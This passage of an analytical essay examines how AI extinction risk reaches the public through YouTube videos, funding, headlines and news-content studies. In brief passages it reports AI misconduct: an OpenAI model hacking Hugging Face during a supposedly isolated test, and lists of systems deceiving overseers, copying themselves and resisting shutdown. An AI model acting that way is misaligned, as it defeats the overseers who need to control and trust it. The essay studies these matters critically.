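The channel's second long video, which offers a rough comparison, told the true story of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. It cost slightly more, about $174,000, and viewers watched a larger share of it (35% against 29%). But it had only 2.7 million views by December, and 3 million by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). Messinger thinks people were less inclined to share it, since links from outside YouTube brought 1.1% of its traffic, against 4% for the *AI 2027* video. The video about an imagined extinction therefore drew more views than the one about a real malfunction, although it also had three more months online and the advantage of being first.

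### What viewers saw before they left

The average view of the *AI 2027* video lasted 29% of its length, or about ten minutes out of a little over half an hour. Some people will have left in the first few seconds and others will have stayed to the end.

The average does set an upper limit on how many stayed. Suppose that 40% of views had run from beginning to end. Those views alone would have brought the average to 40%, even if everyone else had left at once. So at most 29% of views can have been complete, which is about 2.6 million of the 8.9 million. By the same reasoning, at most 58% can have lasted for half the video, because 58% × ½ = 29%. The true shares must be lower, since the people who left early did watch something. (People who skipped ahead to the ending would complicate the sum a little.)

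The 29% figure is not unusual. The figure for an earlier 80,000 Hours video on AI risk was 23.3%, and for one on biological risks it was 34.8%. But leaving early matters more with an argument than with a collection of tips, because the conclusion depends on everything before it. The *AI 2027* story is chronological, so a viewer who leaves after ten minutes has probably seen AI getting better at research and two countries starting to compete over it. The endings and the advice about what to do come later. Someone who has seen only the race might reasonably conclude that America should speed up to win it, which is close to the opposite of what the makers intended.

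Everyone who comes across the video, however, sees its title. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* states the conclusion, so far more people must have seen the conclusion than heard the reasons for it. For each video, the team also makes dozens of versions of the thumbnail, the small picture that people see before they click, and *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that it makes most of them after launch. Messinger calls the testing of titles and thumbnails on YouTube "crucial".

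Cinema audiences are easier to keep than online ones. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. The distributor, Focus Features, presents it on its page *The AI Doc* as the story of a father-to-be trying to work out what is happening with AI. Both directors were expecting children, according to *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tells them on camera that he is expecting a child too and isn't scared.

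The film presents the people most afraid of AI first, then the optimists, and then those in between, according to Daily Entertainment World. Its interviewees include Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of claims about AI. This gives the audience a wider range of opinion than any of the TED talks. It also makes the middle position look sensible, although the truth about a question such as how likely a superintelligence is to resist shutdown need not lie halfway between the views of two groups of interviewees.

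Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It took $1,271,825 at the American box office, about half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers. At around $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 people. If the film lasts about 100 minutes and they all stayed to the end, they watched less than 200,000 hours of it, compared with 1.4 million hours for the YouTube video. Counting people who saw the film abroad or watched it at home would raise its figure.

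### Whether the story makes an argument

Of the viewers who clicked like or dislike on the *AI 2027* video, 97.3% clicked like. Messinger lists several complaints that recurred in the 35,000 comments: that the video was alarmist, that it was too speculative, that it set the United States against China, and that it put too much trust in AI systems that only predict text. The hosts of Increments, a sceptical podcast, replied with a whole episode, *Disbelieving AI 2027*, and called the video a bleak portrayal of life before and after human-level AI.

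The complaint about speculation is partly fair. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought superintelligence could plausibly arrive in 2027, but none of them had that year as their median forecast, the year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. Many of the details also come from their own judgement, and on screen a guess about what a committee would decide looks as solid as an extrapolation from data. Doubts about whether such systems could get anywhere near superintelligence are harder to defend. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 conversation in which Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical guest, still gave about 20%.

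Matt Reardon, a commentator on the video, objected mainly that it makes no argument. This is a more serious objection than alarmism, because a frightening forecast can still be backed by good reasons. The fourth version of the AI has dangerous aims only because the story was written that way. A viewer who doubts that training would produce such aims gets only a fictional example of it happening. If anything, the vividness is a problem, because each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to match events exactly.

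The makers look for stories to which they can attach technical points, so their scripts include some explanation. They also chose a story because their channel was new, and they thought the success of a video about "Why AI might pose an existential risk" might depend more on viewers already trusting the channel. But it is at least as plausible that a story needs more trust than an argument does, because viewers can inspect an argument's premises and reject one, whereas with a detailed forecast they have to rely largely on the forecaster.

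By March 2026 the team had reached a view similar to Reardon's. Messinger and Floyd wrote that they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to go through the whole argument at least once. They did so in a third long video, based on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. The team also interviewed a congressman, a former White House adviser on AI and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. The team also said where it disagreed with the book.

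Even this video adapts a fictional scenario, and some sympathetic viewers had trouble following it. One asked whether it was too technical for a general audience and whether anyone had tested it on one. Another could not tell how the AI in the story, called Sable, had stopped its competitors, or why it released a virus and then exterminated humanity. He accepted that the point might be that nobody could know, but thought the video should have made that explicit. His questions concern the third and fourth steps of the argument: what an AI would gain by harming people, and how it would defeat everyone else. A couple of forum comments cannot show how most viewers reacted, but they suggest that a script can include the whole argument and still leave some viewers confused.

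### What a minute of watching is worth

Several of these channels depend on donations, and donors want to know what they are buying. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit for comparing them, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the number of minutes people spent watching. Where a creator supplied no figures, Marcus Abramovitch assumed that the average view covered 33% of a video. The other terms are weights that he chose:

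- Audience is 1 for a random member of the human population and rises with influence. Abramovitch suggests that a video seen only by the president of the United States might score a billion, though he expects most scores to fall between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average Miles video. If you would swap four minutes of the video for one minute of Miles, it scores ¼.
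- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, and gave the audience a weight of 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition. If alignment is also 1, the score is

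31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1 million ≈ 379 per dollar.

That is slightly above the 150 to 300 that he and Austin Chen give as typical of good channels. By comparison, they estimate that a dollar spent promoting videos with YouTube ads buys about eight minutes of attention before any adjustment.

Most of Miles's score comes from the weight of 12 given to his audience. Without it, his channel gets about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar. On Messinger's figures, the *AI 2027* video got 84 million minutes for $160,000, or 525 per dollar, nearly 17 times as many. If that video's viewers counted as average people, Miles's weight would close most of the gap. Abramovitch chose the weight after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. This is decent evidence that Miles has recruited researchers,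 but people who can name an AI safety YouTuber are a poor sample of the public.

Michaël Trazzi, who posts interviews on YouTube and clips from them on TikTok, objected to both the data and the weights. He said that Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes for his clips by a factor of about ten and had put his costs at $24,000, when he had used only $8,000 of his grant. With his own figures, his score rose from 18 to 389. He added that viewers watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not 33%, and that some channels inflated their counts with advertising. He thought that people mentioned Miles first because Miles had started first, and that this hardly justified weighting Miles's audience three times as heavily as that of Rational Animations.

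Abramovitch replied that unpaid work still takes somebody's time, and that Trazzi's true cost was nearer $26,000. He was right to count that time, but even at the higher cost, Trazzi's minutes would give a score of about 120, nearly seven times the published one. Abramovitch also conceded that a different reference video would have changed the results, and he invited readers to enter their own weights. That is a fair way to handle a matter of taste, but it means the ranking does little to resolve disagreements. The measure also counts the hundredth minute someone watches as highly as the first, although a person who has already watched 99 minutes on AI risk probably has less left to learn.

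### Who pays, and what they cannot yet measure

Much of the money comes from a small group of donors who already consider AI a grave danger. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its listed grants include $6.6 million to 80,000 Hours for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for its marketing in 2025. Only four of 80,000 Hours' 50 staff made videos in early 2026, so these grants pay for far more than videos. Rational Animations told Abramovitch that it had received $4,395,132 in grants. He had traced $2.785 million of its funding to Open Philanthropy and $400,000 to the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Miles received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund.

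UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* advertises Coefficient Giving grants, averaging around $300,000, for work that includes educational video about advanced AI. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* invites applications for 20 paid places on a three-month course, on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of attention. Chen's organisation, Manifund, also raises money for such videos, so he and Abramovitch had a conflict of interest in judging them. A few channels earn their own money. The podcast Cognitive Revolution took in about $500,000 over two years, while Abramovitch estimated its costs at $750,000.

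The large number of well-made videos on AI risk reflects what donors want at least as much as what the public wants. View counts are better evidence of public interest, though they also depend partly on what YouTube recommends. A donor's opinions do not make a video wrong, and 80,000 Hours is open about wanting viewers to help reduce the risk.

None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to watch a video or read an article, but a channel's own statistics cover only clicks, minutes watched, likes and comments. The team could test which thumbnail made people click, but Messinger writes that it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change their behaviour. She estimates that an hour of video might be worth anywhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website.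 When a reader who works on evaluating animal charities asked what the team was trying to achieve, Messinger answered in January 2026 that it had no "end metric" yet and did not know how much impact it was having.

A much smaller channel came closer to measuring an effect. In May 2025 Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using an online tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but apparently led to far fewer emails. The emails don't show that the Siliconversations video changed anyone's mind, since many of the senders may already have been worried about AI.

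## What turns the risk into news

A news editor needs a reason to run a story today, whereas a YouTube channel can release its case for existential risk at any time. In 1965 the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how four Norwegian newspapers had reported crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and listed the features that help an event become news. It helps if the event fits between one edition and the next, is bad or unexpected, and involves famous people. Bostrom's argument lacks the first feature because its premises don't change from day to day, so editors have no obvious day on which to report it.

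Journalists wait to cover existential risk from AI until somebody gives an interview, signs a letter, publishes a book or resigns, and most of the report is then about that event. A reporter covering a resignation has to explain who left, which company they worked for and how their colleagues reacted, and may have only a paragraph to discuss whether the person is right about the risk.

### Famous admirers and a surprise bestseller

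In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned in the Independent against dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction. They took as their starting point *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. That December the BBC interviewed Hawking about the new software that helped him speak, and also asked him about AI. He answered that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and news coverage focused on this answer. His reason was that such a machine could redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. That covers the first step of Bostrom's argument and hints at the fourth, but it leaves out the machine's goals.

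Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter that August, saying AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developers were "summoning the demon". Reports of both men's warnings relied almost entirely on who they were, though neither was an AI researcher.

The New Yorker profiled Bostrom for an odder reason, which was that his dense work of philosophy had become a bestseller. Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) named Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates among those who had echoed or recommended the book, and had room to explain the intelligence explosion. Because it was a profile, readers also learned that Bostrom drank his lunch from a blender, avoided handshakes, chewed nicotine gum and had once belonged to an online group that hoped to abolish death. Such details keep people reading, but they also invite readers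 to judge the argument by the man, as Cegłowski did on stage a year later. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told the magazine that the whole debate was really about religion.

Khatchadourian complained that news coverage caricatured both sides of the debate. One headline was about whether superintelligent machines would kill us all, and another was a declaration that AI would not end the human race. His own article ran under a line about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

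### Two letters, an essay and a departure

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter included the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but no explanation of how that would happen. Reports led with the signatures of Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other people could reject the demand, which also gave reporters a conflict to follow.

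Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for Time on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. His reasons included a version of the line about being made of atoms the AI can use, but much of the reaction was to his proposal that states be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the prediction that everyone would die, without mentioning his reasons for it.

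Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, which the New York Times reported on 1 May, was newsworthy because he had helped invent the methods behind current AI and gave up his job to speak freely about them. He told the paper that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. His revised estimate is expert testimony for the first step of the argument, but it does not address what goals such a system would have.

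Two days later Fortune (2023) based a report on an estimate from Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. He had told the podcast Bankless that the chance of doom might rise to about 50-50 once human-level systems existed. In late April he had published a breakdown of what he meant. He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future by then at 46%. These two outcomes roughly match extinction risk and existential risk in Bostrom's sense. A reader who took "doom" to mean that everyone dies would have put that risk at more than double Christiano's estimate.

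On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign. Leaving out the reasons was sensible for that purpose, but it meant that reporters who wanted to explain the statement had only the list of names to work with.

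### A book that reviewers had to read

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. A new book gives newspapers a date on which to cover the risk and a reason to have a reviewer judge the argument. The Guardian's reviewer took the book seriously. Jacob Aron, in New Scientist, found it readable but thought its case was fatally flawed. Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares had not supported their claims scientifically, and that talk of doom helped the industry it condemned.

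Becker's second objection is weaker than his first, since a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. But the reviews at least discussed whether a machine would acquire dangerous aims, a question that reports on the 2023 statement could largely avoid. The New York Times published a profile of Yudkowsky that week, so the book also produced the other kind of coverage.

### The resignation of September 2026

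On 8 September 2026, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI and joined Anthropic only in July, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

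Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He expected systems that could hack anything and acquire money and influence. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but kept going because it trusted nobody else to get there first. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might become necessary.

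Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and remained in his job, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about what might follow once AI improved itself. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years, and that senior staff tended to be the most worried.

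Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views in about two days, according to Fortune (2026). Other people had resigned with similar warnings and drawn far less attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the post with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million in 48 hours. Such letters had become familiar enough that Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* remarked of Sharma's that a few loaded hints were usually enough to get some headlines.

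Lichtenberg's explanation is mostly about timing. By September many Americans had turned against the industry over data centres and electricity bills, and senators from both parties responded to Coxon within about 48 hours. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right.

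Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says more bluntly that fear sells. He also reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and that Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert does not think this was a conspiracy, since nobody involved expected such a response.

The content of the posts mattered more than these explanations suggest. Sharma had written that the world was in peril, while Coxon named two companies and a deadline. Then a current employee who works on making such systems safe confirmed the fear and put a percentage on it. No current employee gave similar confirmation when Leike resigned. Fortune (2026) also described the support of current employees as unusual in its first report on Coxon's resignation.

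Coxon's finances also became part of the story. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation. This is a good answer to the charge that he was advertising Anthropic, because it is evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show whether his forecast was accurate.

### From the posts to the headlines

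Coxon and Hubinger had used different periods. Coxon's, the end of the decade, was at most a little over four years away, whereas Hubinger's ten years ran until September 2036. Several outlets confused the two periods. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* put Hubinger's period in a quotation attributed to Coxon. The headline of Leong's (2026) report for the technology site HotHardware, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, treated the two men as one person. It also gave him a safety job that Coxon had never claimed to hold and presented a probability spread over ten years as a date.

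Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) made the opposite error. The rest of its headline quoted Hubinger's phrase about killing all humans, pairing his words with Coxon's shorter deadline and omitting his number. The article was a rewrite of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which gave no number or time period in its headline. Its opening sentence, however, summarised all three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Axios then quoted each man accurately, but Raw Story used the slightly imprecise summary in its headline.

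CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the probability in its headline but left out the period it covered, a decade. The article's first sentence, which the user lamplighter (2026) copied to the discussion site Drudge Retort, included the decade, so only people who read no further than the headline missed it. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included the decade in the headline itself, which shows that there was room for it.

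SFist, a San Francisco news site, made the subtlest change. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reduced "more than 10%" to 10%, and her opening sentence gave this as the chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, which she reproduced further down, does not include that condition. Adding it changes the estimate. Suppose that safeguards have an 80% chance of working, and that AI can kill everyone only if they fail. Then a 10% risk overall means a 50% risk if they fail (0.10 ÷ 0.20), whereas a 10% risk if they fail means an overall risk of only 2% (0.20 × 0.10). Readers of SFist's first sentence could reasonably have concluded that the overall risk was several times lower than Hubinger's estimate.

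Maxwell included Hubinger's view that the present risk was low in that same sentence, earlier than most. Raw Story didn't mention this until its tenth paragraph, in a remark that the underlying worry "isn't a threat today". TechSpot mentioned it near the end. Axios said that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, but only after the alarming quotations. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, from India, was the most careful. It stressed that the percentage was Hubinger's personal estimate, not Anthropic's, and that nobody could verify Coxon's claim that executives were more frightened in private.

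TechSpot also attributed Marks's statement to Coxon and reduced "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" to the end of all human life. The words in parentheses were the closest anyone in the exchange came to Bostrom's wider definition. Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan for solving alignment, but TechSpot reported that it had no plan for what to do if everyone died.

Reports explained fairly well why companies would keep building something they feared, because Coxon's account of the race was easy to quote, but they were much vaguer about why an AI would harm anyone. A second article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), listed things an advanced system might do, such as deceiving its overseers, copying itself and resisting shutdown, but didn't explain why it would do them. That explanation is the third step of Bostrom's argument, which Harris had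 also left out on stage ten years earlier. Axios published a separate explainer the same day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which divided the danger into people misusing AI and people losing control of it.

Some outlets avoided the number. PBS's headline, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), mentioned neither a percentage nor extinction. The Next Web led with Coxon's accusation in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), which presents the companies' conduct, more than AI itself, as the problem. According to Maxwell, the BBC covered calls for governments to act, including a former British Treasury minister's call for an international treaty.

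The most sensational headline came from a sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presents a forecast as a threat, although the forecaster plainly dreaded the outcome.

### What "more than 10%" can tell a reader

Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people outside AI labs were so shocked, but it obscures the fact that Boeing could base its figure on decades of flights and crashes, while Hubinger was giving his personal degree of belief about an event that has never happened. Researchers often use such figures as shorthand for great uncertainty.

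In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that a percentage implies an expertise nobody has. No one has observed an AI causing extinction, and no field has a record of predicting it. Gold says most journalists and readers will still take the number for an expert's measurement. He is right, but leaving out the number would not prevent the misunderstanding, because every alternative implies a probability too. For example, Lambert thinks that estimating the probability of annihilation is useless, but in the same paragraph says it is too low to be worth discussing.

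Events will not settle the matter quickly either. Ten years of survival would barely count against Hubinger's forecast, and extinction would leave nobody to revise their estimate. A reader might start out evenly split between Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. The probability that humanity is alive in September 2036 is 0.9 under the first forecast and 0.999 under the second. If humanity does survive until then, the reader should believe Hubinger's figure with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%, down from 50%.

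Figures from different people are also hard to compare. Axios set Hubinger's beside Hinton's 10% to 20%, Musk's "as high as 20%" and a 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not include anyone's extinction. When Hinton gave his range on BBC radio in December 2024, it covered about thirty years. If the risk were spread evenly, 20% over thirty years would be about 0.7% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1%. Hubinger's minimum is therefore the more alarming of the two, although it looks like half of Hinton's maximum. (Neither man thinks the risk is spread evenly, but the sum shows how much a missing period can hide.)

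Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned a "non-zero chance" of AI killing everyone in an Oxford lecture in May 2026, and NDTV used the phrase in its headline, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. This is the least informative version of the warning. Almost anything that is not strictly impossible has a non-zero chance, so readers learn only that Clark would not rule it out.

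Hubinger's estimate shows that he doesn't consider extinction a remote possibility, and it is large enough to matter even if he is badly wrong. If the true probability were a tenth of his estimate, the expected loss among eight billion people would still be 80 million lives. A headline that gave the period it covers, included the words "personal estimate" and linked to his reasons would tell readers most of what they can learn from the number.

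### Two camps, or the evidence for each claim

Journalists usually handle a disputed claim by quoting someone from each side. This can go wrong, as critics of climate reporting have shown. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of the articles they sampled from four American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most climate scientists had agreed on the human causes.

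AI risk differs from that case because experts have no comparable agreement for reporters to misrepresent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Hubinger's view is therefore not a fringe one, but a large share of the field gives lower odds. The answers varied too much with the wording to be good evidence for any exact figure. A report that quoted both sides would at least convey that the experts disagree.

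It would do less well at conveying what they disagree about. Newport, who does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, would be an obvious choice to answer Hubinger. But he also thinks companies are recklessly building one narrow kind of agent, equipped for hacking and left to run unsupervised for days, and he wants them to stop. Lambert calls cyberattacks on infrastructure a risk worth debating and says the laboratories do not watch their models closely enough. Both men share much of Coxon's anger at the companies and disagree with him mainly about self-improvement. Lambert expects it to bring smaller returns than insiders do, because people and computing power remain bottlenecks and AI's abilities are so uneven.

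That dispute is narrower than the one between optimists and doomers, and a reporter could look for evidence on it. Anthropic mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration" in research in its August risk report, as Maxwell notes. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. A reader of Lambert's newsletter replied that this already showed a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. The incident is some evidence that capable systems can pursue a task in ways their makers forbid, but very little evidence that one could defeat everybody who tried to stop it, which is the fourth step and the one that extinction depends on. Reporting this kind of evidence takes more space than two quotations. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", then fell back on the speakers' access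 to unreleased models as a reason to take them seriously.

### Who pays for the reporters

Few newsrooms can spare someone to learn the subject that thoroughly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career journalists to cover AI and places them for months at a time at outlets that have included Time and NBC News. Open Philanthropy, the main backer of the videos about AI risk, has also helped fund the center.

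Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, objects that the same few donors pay for research on extinction, campaigns about it and journalists who report on both. The center replies that its donors have no say over what fellows write and that the host newsroom's editors decide what to publish.

Both accounts could be true. A donor who never sees a draft still affects coverage by paying for one more reporter on AI instead of, say, housing. The Gates Foundation has supported the Guardian's reporting on global development on much the same terms. Somebody could find out whether fellows also favour stories about extinction by comparing their articles with those of colleagues on the same beat. News organisations also receive money from the AI industry. OpenAI has licensing agreements with the owners of the Wall Street Journal, Time and the Atlantic, and in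 2025 it agreed to pay for new local newsrooms at Axios. Publishers say that these deals do not affect their journalism either, but readers need to know about both kinds of payment.

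## How much coverage there is and how it is framed

Existential risk is a minor subject in news coverage of AI, according to researchers who use content analysis, which means counting what a large body of articles contains according to fixed rules. Far more articles deal with what AI products can do, how companies use them and who might lose a job. But so many outlets reported Coxon's resignation that someone following the news in September 2026 might have thought journalists wrote about AI mainly as a threat to human survival.

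### The share of AI news that mentions existential risk

News stories often mention AI, but many of those stories must be mainly about something else. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, collected AI articles from 15 outlets for the years 2022 to 2024. Those from the New York Times made up only 0.9% of its output. The studies cover different years, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

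The best estimate of how much AI coverage mentions existential risk comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a global news database for 41 terms related to AI, kept only national outlets with a published rating for political bias, and managed to download 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported actual or possible harm from AI, summarize each harm in a sentence and sort the sentences into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

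| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

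Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the AI articles in the collection. GPT-4o made many mistakes in sorting. It scored 0.60 against two human coders, where 1 is perfect, and Allaham and colleagues judged about 15% of its labels plainly wrong. But they kept a category only if the model had found at least 70% of the examples that the human coders had put there. If it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and all those it found were correct, the true share would be about 4% (1,180 ÷ 0.7 ÷ 42,853).

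Existential risk ranked fifth out of six categories, but the researchers had dropped six others that GPT-4o recognised poorly, so its rank among all twelve is unknown. The share of articles is also a generous measure, because one sentence about losing control of AI was enough to put a long article about something else into the category. The category also included wars and cyber conflicts that might follow a loss of control, which need not kill everybody or last for ever.

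If 10% of news stories mention AI and about 3% of those mention existential risk, then existential risk from AI appears in about three of every thousand stories. This figure is very rough because the two estimates come from different years and different sets of outlets. The true figure could easily be half or twice as high.

An average over nearly three years also hides bursts of attention. If 3% of a year's AI articles mentioned existential risk, and half of those appeared in a single fortnight, about 39% of that fortnight's AI articles would mention it (0.03 × ½ ÷ 2/52), assuming the total amount of AI coverage stayed level. A reader could reasonably remember only that fortnight. September 2026 may have been such a burst, but the latest counts, including Simon's, stop in June.

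### Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles on harm. Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned it most, in about 9% of such articles, and African outlets least.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at the political difference in the United States while comparing the country with Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used the same database and years as the first study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings. It covers 12,385 articles about harm, of which 7,893 came from 69 American outlets. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications.

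None of the seven categories is for existential risk. Warnings of extinction fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with complaints that AI systems are unreliable. In this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI that might annihilate humankind or escape control, whereas left-leaning ones wrote about weak products, such as a chatbot with no real moral compass and crude, easily broken guardrails. These worries are nearly opposite, because in Bostrom's argument a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent, while a chatbot with flimsy guardrails is dangerous because it does its job badly.

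The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Allaham and colleagues give examples but do not count how often each kind of story appeared, and right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or roughly 460. Most of those outlets' coverage of AI risk concerned other matters. About 43% of their articles covered misuse, including fears that the government would "make AI woke", and 36% covered discrimination or toxic content. In left-leaning outlets, 36% of articles covered misuse, including far-right propaganda, and 25% covered discrimination or toxic content, including biased mortgage algorithms. As late as October 2024, the political disagreement over AI in these outlets was mostly about whose opinions AI would spread and whom it would treat unfairly.

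### Why some researchers find alarm and others optimism

Researchers who measure the general tone of AI coverage have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Some say the press has become alarmist, while others find newspapers full of cheerful business stories. Both can be right, because the researchers read different texts and counted different things.

Findings about AI coverage depend most on when it was published. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, most studies found coverage to be positive on balance. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) studied 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets had published over 11 years. They used software to group the articles by the words they contained, and detected a slight drift towards negative language. They also found that the number of articles had fallen since 2018, and that a handful of reporters wrote a disproportionate share,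 including Cade Metz, who wrote more than 200.

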